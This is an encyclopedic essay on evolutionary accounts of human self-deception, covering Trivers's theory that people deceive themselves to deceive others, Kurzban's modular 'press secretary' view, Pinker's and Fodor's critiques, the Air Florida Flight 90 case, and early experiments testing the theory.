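# Evolutionary accounts of self-deception: Trivers, Kurzban, and Simler and Hanson

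## Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others (1976 to 2011)

Self-deception, in the everyday sense, is believing something false because it suits one to believe it. Evolutionary accounts try to explain why natural selection would have produced minds that do this. In the best-known account, the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. The psychologist Robert Kurzban later recast the idea in terms of a mind made of many specialised parts, and the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson extended it to the hidden motives behind institutions such as medicine and schooling. Trivers used "self-deception" more narrowly than in everyday speech, for cases where a person consciously believes something false while their mind keeps some or all of the true information out of consciousness.

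### The puzzle

When one person lies to another, the liar knows the truth and the listener does not. Self-deception seems to require one person to be both liar and listener. A woman who hides her drinking from herself would have to know how much she drinks in order to hide it, but also not know it for the deception to work. She would have to do this without noticing, because she would not be fooled if she knew she was deceiving herself.

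Self-deception is also hard for biologists to explain because eyes, ears and memory take a lot of resources to build and run, and they benefit an animal by giving it accurate information. In an interview with the journalist Gareth Cook (*The Hidden Logic of Deception*), Trivers recalled meeting this problem in his early twenties, when he was reading Darwin and a friend training as a psychoanalyst was reading Freud. The friend talked constantly of denial and repression. Some of it sounded loony to Trivers, but he thought denial was plainly a real force in everyday life. He could not understand why selection would favour such good organs of perception only to distort the information that reached the conscious mind.

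Explaining self-deception requires deciding whether it is an adaptation or a by-product. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because of a particular effect it had. The heart, for example, is an adaptation for pumping blood. A by-product is a trait that exists because of selection for something else, like the thump the heart makes. False beliefs might themselves have been advantageous, or they might just result when a mind with limited time, patchy memory and strong wishes tries to get things right.

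A behaviour's function, the effect for which it was selected, is also different from its motive, which is what moves the person to act. People eat because they are hungry, but the function of eating is nourishment. So a biologist who holds that the function of self-deception is to fool others is not claiming that a boastful man wants to fool anyone, since he may simply enjoy thinking well of himself.

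Trivers's theory depends on people actually deceiving themselves, which psychologists had hardly tested in the 1970s. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set four conditions for self-deception: a person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware. They looked for a case that met all four and chose people's recognition of their own recorded voices, which many people dislike hearing.

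Gur and Sackeim played sixty undergraduates recordings of themselves and of other people and asked them to identify each voice. They also measured the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with arousal and tends to be larger when people hear themselves. Students sometimes failed to recognize their own voice and sometimes mistook another person's voice for theirs. Even then, their skin response tended to match the correct answer, so a student who denied hearing her own voice usually still reacted as people do to their own voice. When questioned, the students showed no sign of knowing they had made errors. In a second experiment, Gur and Sackeim had sixty undergraduates experience either success or failure before the voice test. Those who had failed more often missed their own voice, and those who had succeeded more often mistook other people's voices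 for their own. This suggests that the errors were motivated, since people who have just done badly have a reason to avoid themselves.

The result became the standard laboratory demonstration of self-deception, but it is weaker than it looks. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, reported that listeners' spoken answers and skin responses disagree in almost the same way when the target is someone else's voice. If so, the mismatch may reflect something general about recognising voices and have little to do with protecting the self. They also offered other explanations for the effects of success and failure. A more basic objection is that a skin response shows only that some process in the nervous system has told one sound from another, as a process in a sleeper's brain may do with the sleeper's own name. A belief is something a person can reason from and act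 on, and nothing in the experiment shows that the students had an accurate belief of that kind about whose voice they heard. Gur and Sackeim did show that an accurate signal can exist somewhere in a person who sincerely reports the opposite, and that might be enough for a theory of self-deception.

### The argument of 1976

Trivers came to self-deception through the study of conflict. In his obituary of Trivers, *The Many Roots of Our Suffering* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker credits him with a series of essays between 1971 and 1975 that explained the major human relationships by how people's genetic interests overlap and diverge. Where interests diverge, deceit can benefit the deceiver. Trivers explained what this implied for the mind in two sentences of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which Jerry Coyne's blog reprinted after Trivers's death (Why Evolution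 Is True, *Two obituaries of Robert Trivers*, 2026).

Trivers started from Dawkins's claim that deceit is fundamental to animal communication. His favourite examples, in the interview with Cook, were males that pass for females. Such a male settles beside a rival who holds a territory, waits for a real female to arrive, and fertilises some of her eggs. The deceived animal loses offspring, so selection favours animals that are better at spotting deceit, which in turn puts pressure on deceivers. A human liar knows that the statement is false, and can give this away through the voice, the face, or a slip in the story. Trivers argued that selection should therefore favour hiding the truth from the liar too, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception. He concluded that the usual assumption, that selection favours nervous systems which give ever more accurate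 pictures of the world, "must be a very naïve view of mental evolution".

Trivers offered this as a conjecture, phrased conditionally and without data. It depends most on the assumption that liars give themselves away. If they could easily learn to hide the signs of lying, selection could have made them better actors without distorting their knowledge of the world. The argument therefore works only if knowledge is hard to conceal and listeners are good enough at reading the signs. Later experiments on lie detection cast some doubt on listeners' ability to do so.

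The theory also requires the false belief to do more good than harm. Suppose a man will get a prize worth 100 units if others believe a claim he makes about himself. If he knows the claim is false, they believe him half the time, so his expected gain is 50. If he sincerely believes it, they believe him 70% of the time, so his expected gain is 70. Sincerity adds 20. But the false belief also affects everything else he does, and he may pick fights he cannot win. He benefits overall only if he loses less than 20 through such mistakes. In general, if sincerity raises the chance of being believed from *p* to *q*, the prize is worth *V* and the loss from mistakes is *C*, self-deception is beneficial when (*q* − *p*) × *V* is greater than *C*.

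The formula suggests that self-deception should be more common about matters that other people care about and cannot easily check, such as one's loyalty or motives, and less common about matters such as the depth of a river one has to cross. It also suggests why Trivers thought the mind would keep an accurate version of the truth. If that version survives outside consciousness and still guides some of what the person does, *C* falls and self-deception becomes more advantageous. Pinker, in an obituary of Trivers quoted by Why Evolution Is True, describes the self in Trivers's theory as divided between a part that runs a self-serving publicity campaign and an unconscious, objective part that stops the person from losing touch with reality. The mind thus holds a double representation, an accurate and an inaccurate version of the same fact.

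In his textbook *Social Evolution* (1985), Trivers illustrated the idea with a quarrel between a husband and wife. Each believes that they are a long-suffering altruist and that the other has been selfish on hundreds of occasions. Neither is lying, which makes each more persuasive. But a couple would quarrel in the same way if each had merely noticed and remembered their own sacrifices better than the other's, with no accurate record stored anywhere in their minds.

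### The full statement of 2011

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the social psychologist William von Hippel and Trivers gave the theory its full psychological treatment. They kept the 1976 argument at the centre and added further benefits of self-deception.

In the original theory, self-deception helps people deceive others by reducing the signs that they are lying. Liars may be nervous about being caught, and their effort to hide it can look stiff or rehearsed. People who believe what they are saying have neither problem. Dolan (2026), in *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, gave this part of the theory partial support with an experiment in which people who were unsure how well they had performed tried to boast about it. Their bodies still showed slight signs of lying, but uncertainty seemed to put them in a state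 between honesty and deceit, in which they could flatter themselves with less physiological stress. However, being unsure falls well short of being self-deceived, and a listener may not notice bodily changes that instruments detect.

Lying is also hard work. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and hold back the truth, all while watching the listener. Someone who believes the story only has to tell it. People also generally punish a deliberate lie more harshly than an honest mistake, so a self-deceived person who is found out can expect milder treatment. To continue the made-up example, suppose the penalty for being disbelieved is 40 for the liar and 10 for the sincere man. The liar's expected gain falls from 50 to 30, and the sincere man's from 70 to 67. Self-deception is now the better strategy as long as the mistakes it causes lose him less than 37.

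The last benefit von Hippel and Trivers described comes from overconfidence, which means rating one's own ability or performance higher than the facts warrant, and it does not depend on any particular lie. They held that overconfident people gain socially because others take confidence as a sign of quality. One study they drew on was *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), in which Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch blended photographs of participants, in steps, with a more attractive or less attractive face and asked each person to pick out the real photograph. People tended to choose a version that was better looking than they were. Because the task asked them to recognise their face, not to rate it, the error looks more like a private belief than like boasting.

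This benefit is the most open to a rival explanation. Many psychologists had held that people inflate themselves because it feels good or keeps them going. Trivers did not deny that it feels good, but a pleasant feeling helps survival or reproduction only if it changes what happens. He told Cook that he believed the evolutionary benefit came from deceiving others more successfully. Spouses who wrongly remember their marriage as steadily improving are more likely to stay married, which is an apparent counterexample, but Trivers was uncertain about cause and effect there.

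Von Hippel and Trivers collected from the existing literature several ways that people come to believe what suits them, most of which are undramatic.

One way people deceive themselves is to stop looking for evidence once it favours what they want to believe. In Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), students tested their saliva for a made-up enzyme condition with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students told that an unchanged strip meant bad health gave it more time, and were more likely to test again, than students told it meant good health. The first group held the bad news to a higher standard without having to suppress anything.

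Biased interpretation affects how people judge evidence they have already received. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and criticized the other. Memory can later be biased in a similar way. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) put students through a study-skills course that didn't help them. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which let them believe they had improved.

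A person who rationalises finds a better reason for their conduct without changing it. Melvin Snyder and colleagues (1979) let people choose between two seats, one of them next to a person with a visible disability. When both seats faced the same film, people did not avoid the disabled person. When the films differed, people avoided the disabled person more often, since they could attribute the choice to their taste in films.

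Coming to believe one's own lie is the route closest to the ordinary picture of self-deception. Quin Chrobak and Maria Zaragoza (2008) showed people a film and then pressed them to invent events that had not been in it. The participants resisted strongly, but eight weeks later they freely reported the inventions as real nearly half the time. These participants knew the truth at the start, while it is unclear whether Ditto and Lopez's students did.

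### How the mind might hold both versions

To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers appealed to dissociations, cases where two mental processes that usually agree produce different results. They proposed dissociations between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. Someone who keeps retelling the flattering half of a story may lose conscious access to the rest, while traces of it still affect their behaviour. Someone may sincerely profess one attitude but respond in line with another when there is no time to think. A quick, automatic judgement may be accurate, while slower, deliberate thought adds a more comfortable one.

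Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested something very like the last of these in *The Duality of Virtue* (2008), a study of moral hypocrisy. Each participant had to divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. They could choose who did which or let a computer decide at random. Most gave themselves the easy task, and then rated how fairly they had acted. Other participants watched someone else make the same selfish choice and rated that. People judged the choice as fairer when it was their own. But when some participants had to hold a string of digits in memory while giving their ratings, they judged their own selfishness about as harshly as observers judged a stranger's.

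The natural reading is that participants' first, automatic judgement was that they had acted unfairly, and that remembering the digits took up the mental effort they needed to excuse themselves. This is better evidence for a double representation than the voice experiment, because participants under load expressed a judgement about fairness in words, whereas Gur and Sackeim had only a skin response as evidence. It isn't conclusive, though, because distracted people may simply apply the rule that selfish choices are unfair, in which case they form the harsh judgement on the spot and need not have been hiding it. The participants were also answering an experimenter, so some of the leniency may have been excuses they did not privately believe.

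The study also fits poorly with von Hippel and Trivers's claim that one benefit of self-deception is reduced mental effort, because in the study the self-serving view takes effort. The two can be reconciled if people do the work in advance, so that the excuse is ready when they have to defend themselves. This would fit a summary of Trivers's book project from the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, the institute where he spent 2008–09, which describes the "immediate" mental effort as lower. But the effort would then be saved at one time by being spent earlier, and nobody has measured whether self-deception reduces the total.

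The dissociation between conscious and unconscious attitudes has held up worst. The evidence for it came largely from implicit measures, which infer attitudes from the speed or slant of responses. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words using shared keys. Someone who sorts faster when Black faces share a key with negative words gets a score showing a negative association. In 2011 it was common to treat such scores as evidence of attitudes that people hid from themselves. Adam Hahn and colleagues undercut this view in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), where people predicted their own scores fairly accurately before taking the test, which means they were largely aware of the attitudes it measured.

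Newer work has also lowered estimates of how well the scores predict behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, described a study that Jordan Axt and colleagues designed with both proponents and sceptics of implicit measures. In the study, 2,114 White American adults played money games with Black and White partners and judged job applicants, then took four indirect tests and five ordinary questionnaires about race. The indirect tests explained about 2.5% of the variation in behaviour beyond what the questionnaires explained. On average, participants showed a pro-White bias on the response-time tests but slightly favoured Black people in their behaviour. Dolan also mentioned another 2026 study in which the results of different indirect tests often did not match.

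The tests do detect something that self-report misses, but the effect is small. A double representation also fits the theory of self-deception only if the hidden version is the accurate one. Von Hippel and Trivers could point to a gap between what people say and how fast they press keys, but they had no good grounds for treating the key presses as the truth about the person. Sceptics think the tests may partly measure knowledge of the surrounding culture. The memory findings and the mental-load experiment do not depend on these tests, so the theory now relies more on them.

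### *The Folly of Fools*

Later in 2011, Trivers published *The Folly of Fools* (Trivers 2011), a book for general readers. He repeated the thesis that self-deception evolved in the service of deceit, and placed it within a much larger natural history of deception. He also made a stronger claim about the arms race than he had in 1976, arguing that detecting deception, and often practising it, had been among the "major forces favoring the evolution of intelligence".

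The cases range from viruses that mimic their hosts to the way nations write their histories. Blister beetles cluster in their hundreds or thousands into the shape of a female bee so that a male bee will try to mate with them and carry them off. Trivers counted a human fetus as a deceiver too, because it releases chemicals into its mother's blood that mimic her own, at about a thousand times the level she produces, and raise her blood sugar. He took the wasteful quantity as a sign of conflict, with the mother's body growing less responsive as the fetus releases more. He told Cook that babies fake distress from about six months, stopping when the audience leaves and starting again when it comes back. He also said that in experiments where an adult tells children not to peek into a box and then leaves the room, most peek, and the brighter ones lie about it more often.

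These cases support the opening premise of the 1976 argument, that deceit is everywhere, but not the later steps, because none of them involves self-deception. The book's examples of self-deception come mostly from human disasters, among them the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in 1982, which Trivers had analysed with the Black Panther leader Huey Newton, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On Iraq, he argued that the planners needed to sell the war at home and so avoided thinking about the occupation, because planning for it would have drawn attention to the costs. The cost term in the formula is at its largest here, and the harm fell mostly on other people. Such cases are interpretations after the fact, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against them, because a planner who was careless, or who knew the risks and lied, would leave much the same record.

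Trivers did not think people should indulge a trait just because it had evolved. He told Cook that he was against self-deception because it meant lying to two people instead of one. He also admitted to very limited success in curbing his own, because he had plenty of insight after a mistake but hardly any in time to prevent the next one.

Opinions of the theory still differed when Trivers died in March 2026. In an obituary, Pinker used the phrase "greatest theoretical brainchild", which Coyne took to mean the theory of self-deception. Coyne replied on Why Evolution Is True that it was perhaps the least important of Trivers's contributions, and ranked the theory of reciprocal altruism first.

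Pinker's picture of a divided self, in which an objective part monitors the rest, is also simpler than the definition Trivers had settled on by 2011. In *The Folly of Fools*, self-deception requires the mind to preferentially keep true information out of consciousness. The mind may still store a true version, unconscious to varying degrees, but if it works fast enough, it need not store one at all. The definition therefore covers the students with the saliva strips and most of the other routes to self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers had collected. But because it no longer requires the mind to hold both a true and a false version, it no longer gives a reason for calling these people self-deceived when they might only be wrong in a way that suits them.

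## Kurzban's modular mind and the dispute over what is deceived (2007 to 2012)

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), published four years before *The Folly of Fools*, Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis proposed an explanation for flattering false beliefs that does not require a self that does the deceiving.

### The argument of 2007

Kurzban and Aktipis started from a common claim in evolutionary psychology, that the mind consists of many modules, each specialised for one function. A heart pumps well partly because it does not also have to filter the blood, and by the same reasoning a system for recognising faces may work better if it does not also have to judge whether food is safe.

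A module also takes in only certain information, a property known as encapsulation. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two equal lines, one ending in arrowheads and the other in inverted arrowheads. The line with inverted arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. Whatever part of the brain produces the apparent length does not use the measurement.

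People who have lost an arm can show a similar split. One patient knew he had no arm but still felt it. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran asked him to reach for a cup with the missing arm, and then pulled the cup away. The man cried out in pain because he had felt his fingers around the handle.

Kurzban and Aktipis concluded that one mind can contain contradictory representations, as long as they are in different modules. This removes the old puzzle of how a person can both believe something and not believe it. Some parts of the patient's brain represent an arm and others do not. Once we know which parts do, and how each affects what he says and does, there is no further fact about whether he really believes he has an arm.

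People decide whether to help, hire or marry someone partly by what they think of that person's traits, abilities and prospects. Kurzban and Aktipis proposed that selection had therefore produced a set of modules, which they called the social cognitive interface, for influencing those opinions. Its representations must be plausible, but they need not be accurate or agree with what other modules contain. A fair tennis player may gain by believing she is the best player at a club where few people have seen her play, but not by believing she could win Wimbledon, because nobody will agree with her.

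The illusion and the phantom arm are good evidence that the brain can hold contradictory representations. They don't support the last step of the argument, because seeing one line as longer than another doesn't make a person look better. Kurzban and Aktipis needed other evidence that what people represent about their own conduct is separate in the same way from what they say about it.

### The press secretary

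Kurzban popularized the idea in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He compared the conscious self to a press secretary, who explains the government's decisions to the public without having made them. People tend to picture it instead as the president, who hears all the reports and makes the decisions. A press secretary who has never heard about the president's illness can deny it without lying.

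Some of the most striking evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that a chicken claw reached only his left hemisphere and a snowy scene only his right. Asked to point to matching cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a snow shovel with his left. His left hemisphere also produced his speech, but it had not received the snowy scene. When the experimenters asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

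The patient answered without hesitation and was not lying, so the experiment shows that people can explain their own behaviour fluently and sincerely without any access to its cause. It doesn't show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected. The story about the chicken shed also wasn't flattering, so the experiment is better evidence that the press secretary can be ignorant than that its ignorance is useful.

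Mather and Hurst (2010), reviewing Kurzban's book in *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them*, describe a press secretary that can draw on other modules or ignore them to keep its deniability. Kurzban called this strategic ignorance. An experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) shows why ignorance might be useful. When people could take $5 and give a stranger $5, or take $6 and leave the stranger $1, most chose the even split. Other participants chose between $5 and $6 without knowing whether taking the larger sum would hurt or help the stranger. They could find out by clicking a button, but about half did not, and far more of those who did not look took the $6 than the $5. By choosing not to look, they could truthfully say they had not known how their choice would affect the stranger, and they did not have to believe anything false.

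Kurzban explained hypocrisy in a similar way. In a short statement, *Hypocrisy*, he asked readers to imagine a creature whose words and actions always matched because they all came from one central system. Human words and actions, he argued, come from different systems with different functions, so over a lifetime they are bound to conflict. He told WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia, that one part of the mind leads people to condemn others for breaking moral rules while other parts pursue the person's own advantage. He did not think this excused anyone, and he believed people should still hold each other to account.

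Kurzban overstated his case when he wrote in the book that the modular design of the mind "guarantees hypocrisy". Separate systems would explain inconsistency in general. A review in Times Higher Education mentions the economist Steven Landsburg's puzzle about why people lock the refrigerator at night when they could just decide not to snack. A modular mind makes this less puzzling, since the systems that respond to food may put more weight on immediate rewards than the systems that deal with health. But locking the refrigerator isn't hypocrisy, which involves condemning others for what you do yourself. If modules merely conflicted, people should behave better than they preach as often as they behave worse. To explain why hypocrisy tends to favour the hypocrite, Kurzban needs the further claim that people benefit both from condemning others and from breaking the rules themselves.

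### Whether anyone is deceived

Kurzban's *Two problems with "self-deception"* (2011) was one of the commentaries published alongside von Hippel and Trivers's 2011 article. Kurzban accepted that being wrong can be an advantage in dealing with other people, but he objected to both halves of the word "self-deception". He doubted that there is a single self to deceive, and thought talk of modules described the facts better. In the split-brain experiment, the information about the snow never reached the left hemisphere, so the right hemisphere had not tricked it.

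A company's accountant who never sees the sales figures has likewise not been deceived by the sales department. But if the accountant received every good figure and none of the bad ones, we would suspect that someone was choosing what to send. Kurzban faces the same problem, because Mather and Hurst describe a press secretary that may receive only filtered information, so that what it tells the public is too favourable. A filter that stops bad news has to respond to whether the news is bad, so Kurzban cannot explain flattering errors by a mere lack of connection between modules. He can still do without a deceiver, because natural selection could have produced such a filter without any part of the mind intending to mislead another.

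Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argued that self-deception cannot have evolved to help people deceive others. A person who has deceived himself believes what he says, so when he repeats it to others he is mistaken but not deceiving them. She also thought that the theory that it did evolve for this purpose made it harder to understand why self-deception is so easy and common. The difficulty may be that if people are so hard to fool that liars need to believe their own lies, it is odd that they fool themselves so readily.

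Von Hippel and Trivers replied to the commentators in *Reflections on Self-Deception* (2011) and held that none of the objections required major changes to the theory. Their dispute with Kurzban was partly about words, since they too had assigned the true and false versions to different mental processes. Fridland's first point is correct if deception requires an intention to mislead, but biologists use the word for any signal that benefits the sender by misleading the receiver. The blister beetles that Trivers described, for example, cluster into the shape of a bee without intending to mislead. In the biologists' sense, a sincere boaster can deceive an employer, and selection can favour his sincerity because of its effect on the employer.

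Von Hippel and Trivers's list of ways people avoid the truth offers an answer to the second point. Someone who stops looking for evidence as soon as what he has found suits him doesn't have to convince a listener who may be suspicious, as a liar does.

### Pinker's two minds

Steven Pinker admired the theory. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), he wrote that Trivers's 1976 sentence might have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences. But he thought that psychologists, at times including von Hippel and Trivers, applied the theory too widely. They used it to explain optimism and confidence by saying that people who overrate their chances try harder. Pinker argued that the explanation fails in such cases because nobody else is being fooled.

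He compared two minds facing a venture that is worth taking even though it has only a 35% chance of success. The first mind acts only when it puts the chance of success above 50%, so it takes the venture only because it overestimates the chance at 70%. The second estimates the chance correctly and acts on anything above 30%, so it takes the venture without needing a false belief.

The error matters because other decisions may depend on the same estimate. Suppose, adding made-up payoffs to Pinker's example, that success gains 7 units and failure loses 3. Both minds then gain 0.35 × 7 − 0.65 × 3 = 0.5 units on average from the venture. Someone then offers each mind an even bet of 10 units that the venture will succeed. The bet loses 3 units on average. The second mind can set a different threshold for each decision, so it declines. The first mind accepts because it estimates the chance of success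 at 70% and so expects to gain 4 units.

Pinker used the example of a thermometer. Someone who keeps dressing too warmly could alter it to read 70° when the temperature is 65°, and would then dress correctly. But at 30° it would read 35°, and they would leave their potted plants outside to freeze. It would be better to leave the thermometer alone and put on a sweater at 60° instead of 65°. In general, when more than one decision depends on the same information, it is better to change the rule for the decision that is going wrong than to distort the information.

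This changes when the person has to persuade someone else. Suppose an investor will fund the venture only if she thinks it has at least a 60% chance of success. A person with the second kind of mind, who estimates the chance at 35%, can lower his own threshold but not hers. He must either admit to 35% and lose the money or lie and risk being caught. A person with the first kind of mind believes the chance is 70% and can say so without lying. It would be best to use the 35% estimate for one's own decisions and believe 70% when talking to the investor, which requires two representations.

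Pinker reserved the term "self-deception" for minds with two representations, in which the part with the accurate one controls what information reaches the other part. A thermostat that reads too high is inaccurate, but it would be odd to call it self-deceived. He asked whether there was evidence that the people in Epley and Whitchurch's experiment, who picked out improved photographs of their own faces, had a more accurate picture of themselves somewhere in the brain. If they did not, they had a bias in a single representation, and the theory of self-deception was not needed to explain it.

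Evolution may never have found the better design. Changing one estimate may have been easier than changing many decision rules, and Pinker's argument cannot rule this out. He answered that we need a standard of good design to test evolutionary explanations against, since otherwise we can explain any quirk of the mind by saying it had to be that way. That is a fair demand of anyone who calls optimism an adaptation, but it does not show that people's estimates are accurate.

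Pinker's argument that self-deception requires a double representation is weaker when there is an audience to persuade. Keeping an accurate figure as well would make the inflated one less harmful to believe, but selection could favour the inflated figure on its own if it was persuasive enough. Von Hippel and Trivers did not accept that self-deception requires two stored versions. They argued that a person can deceive others by keeping a fact from them, and can likewise deceive himself by never finding it out. This is a reasonable use of "self-deception", but anyone who uses the term this way also has to show that the bias exists because it persuades other people.

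### Flight 90

Trivers and Kurzban disagreed about how to apply the theory to the crash of Air Florida Flight 90. On 13 January 1982, the plane took off from Washington in heavy snow, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had not switched on the engines' anti-ice system, which caused a gauge to show more thrust than the engines were producing. It also blamed the captain for taking off with snow or ice on the wings and for not stopping the takeoff when the copilot questioned the readings. Air Florida disputed this and blamed the design of the Boeing 737 and ice that it said nobody could have detected.

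Trivers and Newton (1982), in *The Crash of Flight 90*, argued from the cockpit recording that the captain had deceived himself. When he and the copilot checked the wings for buildup, the captain reported "a little" on his side, while the copilot reported a quarter to half an inch all the way along his. The copilot remarked that de-icing gave a false sense of security. The captain answered that it satisfied the federal authorities, and the two then imagined a better system, with trucks de-icing planes on the runway. The plane took off 49 minutes after its last de-icing.

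The copilot was at the controls, and during the takeoff he repeatedly said the instruments looked wrong. The captain took 11 seconds to respond, then told him the reading was right and they had reached 80 knots. The copilot said he still didn't think it was right, then that maybe it was, then that he didn't know. Eight seconds later they reached the speed at which they had to commit to taking off.

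In his 2012 review of Trivers's *The Folly of Fools*, Kurzban agreed that the captain had been too optimistic but saw no clear case of self-deception. If self-deception serves to fool others, it works by what Kurzban called belief copying, in which one person's false belief leads someone else to believe the same thing. For example, a man who overrates his strength may convince a rival to back down. Kurzban thought the captain had simply made a bad decision, and that a false belief could not help him by fooling anyone.

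The captain did have an audience in the copilot. Trivers and Newton argued that the captain kept signaling to him that the flight was routine, and the copilot's doubts did weaken. But the captain had nothing to gain by persuading a man who would crash with him. Trivers and Newton suggested that a confident front had often worked for the captain in the past, as a bluff may frighten off an evenly matched rival in an animal fight, and had become a habit. They presented this as something they imagined and gave no evidence from his earlier flights.

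It is also unclear whether the captain meets Pinker's condition. Trivers and Newton thought that both men knew the plane needed de-icing again and escaped into a fantasy about how it might happen. Their exchange about de-icing is the best evidence in the recording that the captain had an accurate view of the danger, but pilots can complain about a bad procedure without believing that it is about to kill them. The captain's last words, "I know it", were his reply when the other man said they were going down. The stall warning had already sounded by then, so the words do not show what he knew on the runway.

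Trivers later told Cook that 80% of crashes happen when the captain is flying, although captains fly only about half the time. He attributed this to copilots' reluctance to challenge captains. Flight 90 fits this pattern poorly, because the copilot was flying and did raise doubts. Trivers and Newton had even argued that the passengers would have had a better chance if the captain had been flying.

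Kurzban found the same looseness elsewhere in Trivers's book. Trivers counted young children's preference for playing with members of their own group as self-deception, though it is hard to say what truth they are hiding or from whom. He also suggested that a man who wrongly thinks women are interested in him will pursue more of them and so have more success. Pinker's argument applies here, because the false belief works by making the man persist. He would do better to judge each woman's interest correctly and be willing to try even when his chances are low, since he could then also notice a better prospect. Kurzban did allow that a readiness to adopt false beliefs might have been useful in ancestral conditions and do serious harm in modern ones. That could explain Flight 90 without any benefit to the captain, but it would also mean that almost no harmful error could count against the theory.

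### Fodor's objections

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had done much to introduce modules into psychology, attacked Kurzban's view. Fodor thought that parts of perception were modular but thinking was not. In an earlier essay he had written that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and "by God, it had better be me". Kurzban (2011) answered, in an excerpt from his book, that he did not know what Fodor meant by "somebody", "in charge" or "me". He guessed that the conscious modules do relatively little of what the mind does, and thought they seem important because consciousness is the only thing the brain does that feels like anything.

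In his review of the book in the London Review of Books (2011), Fodor gave a better reason for wanting something in charge, which is that people combine their beliefs. Someone who knows that the train leaves at six and that the station is twenty minutes away will set off by twenty to six. If separate modules held these facts and neither had access to the other, it is hard to see how anyone would catch the train. Fodor argued that people usually do draw such inferences when much is at stake, and that this is why their actions so often succeed. A theory of how people keep contradictory beliefs separate therefore also has to explain how they combine compatible ones.

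Fodor also criticized Kurzban's argument that preferences depend too much on context for the mind to keep them in a list. Kurzban said such a list would need separate entries for coffee, coffee in the morning, coffee when there is also wine, and so on. Fodor replied that a mind made of modules would need a separate module for each entry, so it would be no simpler than the list.

Fodor's hostility came partly from his doubts about natural selection itself, which few biologists share. These two objections don't depend on those doubts, and neither does a more general reason to doubt that the mind is made wholly of modules. Even if selection shaped the mind to solve many different problems, it need not have produced a separate part for each, because one ability to learn or reason might solve several.

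Kurzban had an answer to much of this in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), written with Clark Barrett. They argued that "module" should mean only a mechanism specialised for a function, and that a module need not be sealed off as Fodor had described. The information a module takes in depends on its function. Fodor's traveller could therefore catch the train, because one module could take in the time of day as well as the drink on offer, and others could specialise in combining information from many sources.

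But if modules can share information, modularity no longer explains why the press secretary module lacks access to the real reasons for a person's conduct. Outside knowledge can affect even perception. A picture that looks like meaningless blotches can become clear once someone says what it shows. The Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, persists even after a person has measured the lines and knows they are equal. In the split-brain patient, a surgeon had cut the connection between the hemispheres. When a healthy person gives a flattering account of their own conduct, Kurzban would need separate evidence that the true reasons are out of reach, since the person might know them and prefer not to say.

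## Experiments on whether self-deception helps people persuade (2011 to 2026)

Von Hippel and Trivers admitted in 2011 that nobody had tested whether people deceive themselves more when they have others to deceive. They had shown that people often believe what suits them, but several other theories predict that too. To test Trivers's theory, researchers have to find out whether having someone to persuade changes what people believe privately, when nobody else will see their answers. They also have to find out whether the changed belief makes people more persuasive, since someone might come to believe a claim and still not convince anyone else.

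### The first tests

Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda (2014) asked 73 students to judge their own and each other's performance on a course, and compared the answers with the students' grades. In *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, a review of the experimental literature, Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra (2025) report that classmates overrated students who overrated themselves and underrated those who underrated themselves. The link weakened as the students got to know each other. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a charming student may hear flattering opinions and come to share them.

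In a memory experiment by Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang (2014), Chinese students studied some items and then had to deceive either an equal or someone of higher status, such as a teacher. Those facing the higher-status person remembered fewer items than they did later, when alone. They may have lost conscious access to the truth while it could give them away and regained it once the danger had passed. That would be a double representation, which most of the other experiments do not test for. But fear of being caught can also make people forget, and forgetting would support Trivers's account only if it made the lie more convincing.

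Wright and colleagues (2015) found that people who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception were less credible than others when they lied about their social attitudes. This seems to count against Trivers's theory, but these people knew they were lying. The theory gives an advantage to people who believe the particular thing they are saying, not necessarily to those who think well of themselves in general.

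Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) came closer to what the theory requires, and Scientific American's *Living a Lie* called their result the first evidence for Trivers's 1976 idea. They paid people to write a persuasive text presenting a man as likeable or dislikeable. The writers first watched short videos of him behaving well, badly or neutrally, and could stop whenever they liked. They watched less when the first videos suited their task. The writers' private opinions of the man moved towards what they had to argue, and those who believed their own case were more convincing. The belief that changed was about someone else, though, and the videos that changed it also supplied material for the text. A writer who had seen mostly good behaviour might have written a better tribute without believing it.

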